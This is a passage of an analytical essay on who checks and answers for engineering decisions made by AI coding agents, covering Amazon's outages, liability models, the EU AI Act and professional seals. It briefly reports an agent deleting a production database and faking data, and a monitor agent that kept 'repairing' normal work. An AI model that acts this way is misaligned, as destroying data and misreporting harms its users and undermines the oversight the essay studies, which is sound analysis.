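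Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI", and that the company's systems had let a user error spread too far. But it also attributed the error to "an engineer following inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

That explanation makes it hard to accept that AI played no part in the cause. Amazon may be right that no AI-written code was involved, but an engineering decision can come from an agent even if a person types every line. This engineer seems to have made a commission error, as did the students in Skitka's experiment who followed a flight aid's wrong instructions. A company that counts only AI-written code would miss such errors.

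It is unclear whether Amazon introduced a sign-off rule. The Financial Times, citing the briefing note, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this. An earlier Fortune article (2026) reported that Amazon denied having such a requirement. The note may have described a proposal, or a rule for only some teams.

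Such a rule might not have caught the wiki error. If it covered only AI-written code, the change would have been exempt. If it also covered changes based on an agent's advice, the senior engineer would still have needed to know that the wiki was out of date. Updating or deleting the page would have taken less work and helped everyone who relied on it.

Outsiders can't determine how much AI contributed to Amazon's outages overall. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that the company has published no data that others could use to check this. The most useful figure would be the incident rate per change, with and without AI assistance, for changes of similar size and risk.

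### Control without reading the code

The healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied shows how a person can keep some control after giving up line-by-line review. Its operator, who had no software training, controlled the points where the agents' work took effect or became permanent. She approved every release and decided which lessons the agents could add to their standing instructions.

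An AI agent that hadn't seen the development conversation reviewed each change, and she could order wider audits by other new agents. For difficult decisions, she had models from several companies answer the same question without seeing one another's answers. These answers were more independent than the everyday reviews, which used the same family of models that had written the code.

Ferris and Bonilla compared the checks she had accumulated with four outside security references that she hadn't consulted when building them. Her checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%, which is impressive for someone without training. But this figure measures how many dangers she had a check for, not how many faults the checks caught. Some checks, such as the backup monitors, did not work as intended.

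Lemkin's accident could hardly have happened on this platform, because file permissions and the system's design kept the agents away from production data. The most damaging incident came from the monitor, which kept "repairing" normal work. The operator had restricted it less effectively than the agents that wrote the software.

Her experience suggests four questions to ask about any automated check:

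- Does it observe the result that matters, or only something easier to measure?
- Is there evidence that it ran?
- Would a missing result be visible?
- Could a wrong result trigger a harmful action before a person sees it?

An operator can answer these questions without reading the platform's code, but may need an expert to establish what the check actually observes. Ferris and Bonilla did not measure whether their operator's methods reduced defects, and a single operator who helped design the process may remember it too favourably.

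### Why case reports can mislead

Delegated decisions that work don't prompt inquiries. The Joint Authorities Technical Review describes delegation as common practice among aviation regulators, and puts the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. The two 737 MAX crashes show how delegation can fail, but not how often it does. The same is true of failures by coding agents, since ten reported database deletions would imply a much higher failure rate in a thousand sessions than in ten million.

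Successful interventions can also go unrecorded. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on the same aircraft. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew which switches to use. After landing, the captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of those switches, so the next day's crew didn't know what had saved the aircraft.

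Incident databases can introduce errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) includes a machine-written explanation that attributes "permanent data loss" to the Replit incident, although Lemkin recovered his data. Counting permanent losses from such records could overstate the harm.

Investigators may also find it harder to reconstruct decisions made by agents. The House committee had about 600,000 pages of records and could interview the people involved. Kainan and Hershman write that when an agent's session ends, there is "no colleague to ask". A complete transcript could be better evidence than a manager's memory, but only if the company keeps it and can link it to the change that caused the problem.

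Hindsight makes faults look more obvious than they were. An investigator who knows that a single sensor brought down two aircraft will quickly notice an email about single-sensor failures. In 2015, the concern in that email was one of many about a large project, and the published findings don't show how many equally worrying concerns turned out to be harmless. A one-line formula exposes the Sleipner error, but someone first had to suspect that particular wall. NAFEMS recounts that one of its founders had noted in the early 1970s that modelling errors were common. That warning was sound, but it didn't help anyone choose which of 23,000 pieces to check.

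Researchers could measure this effect by giving experienced engineers the documents that the original reviewers had, mixed with documents from projects that went well, without revealing which projects failed. If most of the engineers found the fault and raised few false alarms, the original review was probably careless. If few found it, blaming the reviewer would be unfair, and telling the next reviewer to be more careful would probably achieve little.

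## Who answers for a decision that no person examined

When an engineer approves an agent's change, the record shows her name whether or not she understood it. If she had fifteen minutes to review two hours of the agent's work, she may have approved a database design without enough time to judge it. A human author could at least have explained the design to her, or later to an investigator. With an agent, a firm can have a named approver but nobody who knows why the design was chosen.

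If a design fails and does harm, someone usually has to answer for it. Who that is affects oversight as well as fairness, because people and firms have more reason to pay for checking when missed faults will cost them money.

### The nearest person, or nobody

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described one likely outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The nearest human operator takes the blame when a system she barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish named this pattern after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

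In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators faulted the driver, but they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some of the blame, but Uber had given her a job monitoring automation, and Bainbridge had argued 35 years earlier that people do such jobs badly.

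The opposite risk is that nobody answers for the decision. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He argued that the maker of a learning machine can't predict what it will do and the user can't control it, so blaming either may seem unfair. Large organisations can create such gaps without AI. For example, a jury acquitted the only person prosecuted over the 737 MAX.

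An inquiry can blame people too much or too little for the same incident. Attributing Amazon's December outage only to "user error" would put the whole failure on the engineers, while attributing it only to the AI would excuse whoever granted the excessive permissions.

### Why unchecked work can pay

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms will deploy more and more work that nobody has checked. They assign two costs to each task:

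cost to automate = h / (K × A)

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here h is the task's complexity, K is computing power and A is the knowledge available to the AI. In the second formula, w is an expert's wage, t is how long it takes to find out whether a result was right, and S is the expert's experience. A firm automates the task if doing so costs less than a person's wage. It has the result checked only if checking costs less than B, the most it is willing to pay for safety.

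Doubling K halves the cost to automate a task but doesn't change the cost to verify it. As K grows, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check, which Catalini and colleagues call the runaway risk zone. Hiring more experienced experts may not make checking cheaper. If someone with twice the experience works twice as fast but earns three times as much, each check costs 1.5 times as much.

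Unchecked work can pay because the firm often bears only part of the harm. Suppose 2.5% of an agent's changes are faulty, an escaped fault does damage worth 200 hours of work, and a half-hour review catches half of the faults. On average, each review prevents

0.025 × 0.5 × 200 = 2.5 hours

of damage, or five times what it costs. A firm that bears all the damage would review every change. A firm that bears a tenth of it, because customers bear the rest, saves itself only 15 minutes per half-hour review, so it does better by skipping them. It needs to bear at least 20% of the damage before reviewing pays. But if the agent's fault rate fell below 0.5%, skipping the review would be better for everyone, so unchecked work isn't always a sign that something has gone wrong.

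The prediction that the gap will keep widening assumes that verification will always take human time, which is too strong an assumption for much of engineering. A short hand calculation could have exposed the Sleipner error long before the platform sank, so a check can be quick even when an error would otherwise take years to show. A proof checker can verify a program without an expert reading each line. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can safely use results they don't understand if checking them is easy. They also consider AI checkers, which get cheaper as computing power grows, but warn that a checker with the same blind spots as the author would create false confidence.

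The experiments on code review suggest that errors shared by author and checker, rather than human hours, may increasingly limit the verification of routine code. Human time still limits the work of deciding what a system should do and judging designs that nobody can test in advance. Catalini and colleagues measure neither cost, so they can't show how much engineering work is of this kind.

Their argument about who bears the harm doesn't depend on the assumption. Even if a thorough check cost a few cents, a firm that bore none of the damage would have no financial reason to buy it. In their model, a firm spends more on verification as its share of the harm it must pay for rises, and as it runs more agents.

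### Should the user or the developer pay?

Making firms pay for harm leaves open which firm should pay. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares holding the AI's user liable with holding its developer liable. In its model, an engineer can leave a system alone or make a risky change worth V to her. With probability q, conditions are bad and the change does harm H to other people. She then also suffers a reputational loss d, which she can't pass on to anyone.

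An AI advises her on whether conditions are good. It is reliable with probability p and otherwise guesses, so it is right (1 + p)/2 of the time. She can check the advice at a cost of k. If the AI guessed, the check reveals this with probability m.

If the engineer has to pay for the harm, she bears every cost to society, so she checks exactly when checking is worthwhile. If the developer pays instead, she risks only her reputation and may go ahead without checking. But when the engineer is liable and the developer isn't, the developer gains nothing in the model by investing in accuracy, because buyers can't observe how much it invested.

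The table uses the values from De Chiara and colleagues' illustration (V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2). It shows the combined expected gain to user and developer, after paying for any harm, compared with not using the AI.

| How often the AI is right before the developer invests | User liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0 (developer doesn't sell) |
| 75% | 1.12 | 0.99 |
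| 90% | 2.04 | 2.19 |

The top row shows how developer liability can lead to too little adoption. A liable user would check the AI's advice and benefit from having the AI. A user who isn't liable would follow any favourable advice unchecked, and the developer would lose 0.12 on average even after improving the AI, so it sets a price that nobody will pay and a useful tool goes unused. Developer liability does better once the AI is right more than about 83% of the time, because the developer's investment in accuracy is then worth more than the user's checks.

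De Chiara and colleagues also suggest that a user worried about her reputation might avoid the AI under developer liability because she knows she won't check it. Their payoff formulas don't support this if the AI's accuracy and price stay the same. Shifting the harm to the developer never makes any of the user's options worse, so if she would use and check the AI when she is liable, she would also be willing to do so when the developer is.

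If buyers could observe an AI's accuracy, user liability would give both sides the right incentives. Trustworthy public error rates would strengthen the case for this rule. A compromise would hold the user liable unless she checked the advice, but she may then check only to escape liability. Courts would also need proof that she had checked. If they accepted a recorded approval as proof, the compromise would reward approvals that are weak evidence of a real check.

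Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, find that full user liability is best when users judge the AI accurately. When users overrate the AI, they make too little effort and the manufacturer can profit from their mistake, so splitting liability between the two can work better.

Both papers are theoretical and treat the user as one person who decides, checks and pays. In an engineering firm, the employer usually pays the damages while an engineer does the checking. Liability then affects her only through her pay, her career and the time her employer gives her to check.

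### Europe's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them, as appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
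- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state

The list gives overseers the power to stop a system but sets no minimum share of decisions they must review or faults they must catch. It requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match, with some exceptions. A regulator might interpret the word "effectively" as requiring more, but a provider could plausibly claim to comply even if overseers missed most faults.

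These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of those standards had appeared by then.

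Most coding agents will probably fall outside Article 14 even after it applies. The Annex III areas listed by the law firm Arthur Cox include biometrics, education, employment and critical infrastructure, but not software development in general. In critical infrastructure, only safety components count. Draft examples from the European Commission treat an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not one that warns a grid operator of a likely outage. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can also qualify if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. An AI that controls water pressure might therefore count, but an agent that wrote ordinary code for the controller probably wouldn't.

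Where Article 14 does apply, it could create moral crumple zones. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that, after harm occurs, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. If those instructions require more attention than a person can sustain, the provider could meet its own duty and leave the overseer to take the blame.

### Software as a product

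EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to apply the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defect won't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates. He builds his own software with Claude Code in Austria and plans to start testing his first app with other users in mid-December. If he sells it, he will be its manufacturer, even if an agent wrote every line. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament.

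For the harms it covers, the directive largely closes the responsibility gap, because the manufacturer is liable whether or not anyone read the code. An approval that missed the defect doesn't reduce that liability. But the directive covers few of the failures described so far. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that the directive covers harm to people and not lost money. It also covers some damage to property and data, but not to data used for professional purposes. A patient injured because an infusion pump had the wrong alarm limits could claim, but Lemkin couldn't have claimed for his business database, nor could the shop's customers for a double charge.

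The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to cover more kinds of harm, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want liability rules back, while a leading centre-right member considers the AI Act sufficient.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the makers of the most powerful AI models must name who oversees, owns, monitors and independently assures the management of systemic risk. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do this work. Engineers who approve AI agents' changes could benefit from similar guarantees, but the code doesn't cover them.

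### What an engineer's seal promises

Structural engineering has a stricter approval rule. In the United States, licensed engineers must seal the plans for many buildings and bridges, and may seal only work done under their "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers interprets this as active involvement from conception to completion, so reviewing finished documents without having taken part in the design doesn't qualify.

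The society's ethics board has applied this principle to AI, in a case where an engineer gave AI-drafted plans only a high-level review and the client then found wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board found that the engineer had not kept responsible charge, though it didn't object to the use of AI itself. Under this standard, an engineer could seal an agent's work if they had set the requirements, chosen between designs and checked the critical calculations, but not if they first opened it at the end.

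The rule is thus meant to keep formal authority with someone who has the information. An engineer who seals work she didn't direct also risks her licence. But a seal doesn't record how closely the engineer was involved, so a busy one could still stamp work she barely knows.

Software has no general equivalent. The United States stopped offering a licensing exam for software engineers in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in six years. Some safety-critical fields come closer. Randall notes in *Someone still has to sign it* that standards for avionics, medical devices and cars require companies to trace each requirement through code and tests, with named engineers responsible at each step.

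### What vendors' contracts cover

If a coding agent writes a faulty change, its vendor is unlikely to pay for the damage. Several large vendors will defend customers against claims that generated code infringes someone's intellectual property, subject to conditions and caps. According to Randall, none covers damage from incorrect code. This is one developer's account of the market, and large customers may negotiate better terms.

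He gives a plausible reason for the difference. A vendor can estimate how many copyright claims it will face and cap what it pays. The cost of a bug depends on the customer's business, which the vendor doesn't control. The same bug might take up a hobbyist's afternoon or cost a bank millions.

These contracts closely resemble user liability in De Chiara and colleagues' model. They give customers a reason to check, but do little to make vendors invest in accuracy that customers can't see. Competition gives vendors some reason to invest anyway, particularly in abilities that public benchmarks measure. Catalini and colleagues expect vendors to eventually compete by insuring the results of their agents' work, but according to Randall, vendors of coding agents don't do this yet.

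### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. The requirement still makes a faulty system look acceptable, because officials can point to the person overseeing it. It also shifts responsibility from those who chose the system to those who operate it. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it.

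Green's argument applies well to permission prompts. If people approve most dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, a rule that someone must approve each command offers little protection and makes it easy to blame whoever approved it. The argument applies less well to code review, where people caught many bugs that the best agent missed. Green's demand for evidence is therefore more useful than a general rejection of human oversight. A firm could plant errors to find out where human approval helps, and require it only there.

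One reply to Green is that liability and insurance can motivate firms to check properly. A firm that must pay for harm gains nothing from an approver who finds no faults, so it has reason to give her more time, buy a better tool or keep the agent away from dangerous work. If nobody can check the agent effectively, the firm must decide whether the agent is good enough to use unchecked, a decision that an oversight rule lets it avoid by appointing an approver.

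Insurers have paid for engineering checks before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold insurance together with regular inspections by its own engineers. It had an interest in finding cracked boiler plates because it paid when boilers exploded. An insurer of agent-written software would also need inspections that predict losses. Without them, insurance could weaken a firm's reason to check its software, since the insurer would pay for failures. Insurers may also refuse to cover the risk. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large US insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

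The reply also depends on victims being able to trace the harm and claim compensation for it, but nobody will sue over a codebase that gets slightly harder to maintain each month.

### Signs of changed practice

There is little evidence yet that legal duties or liability have improved how people check AI-made engineering decisions. Article 14 doesn't apply yet, and the directive's deadline is still days away. The experiments on accountability had mixed results, and none of them tested legal liability.

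Audit standards may already have had some effect. SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which business customers often expect software suppliers to meet, call for evidence that someone approved each change and for separation between the people who write changes and those who approve them. Randall reports that GitHub's coding agent can't approve or merge its own pull requests, and that the developer who assigned the work can't approve them either. He sees this as the auditors' principle of separation built into a product.

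Such a rule makes the approver independent and able to stop a change, but only if the team requires approvals. It can't make the approver read the change, which also worries Randall. The approver takes the blame if the change fails and gains nothing if it works, and an approval signed without reading the change would still pass the audit.

Many software teams already let routine updates to the outside code they use merge without human approval. Tools such as Dependabot propose the updates, which merge automatically once the tests pass. In Randall's view, the human approval that came before was only for show. Someone still answers for the updates, because a person decided which kinds of change may merge without approval and recorded that decision in a settings file that colleagues can review. The decision is small enough for one person to examine properly, and she can reverse it if the updates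 start causing trouble.
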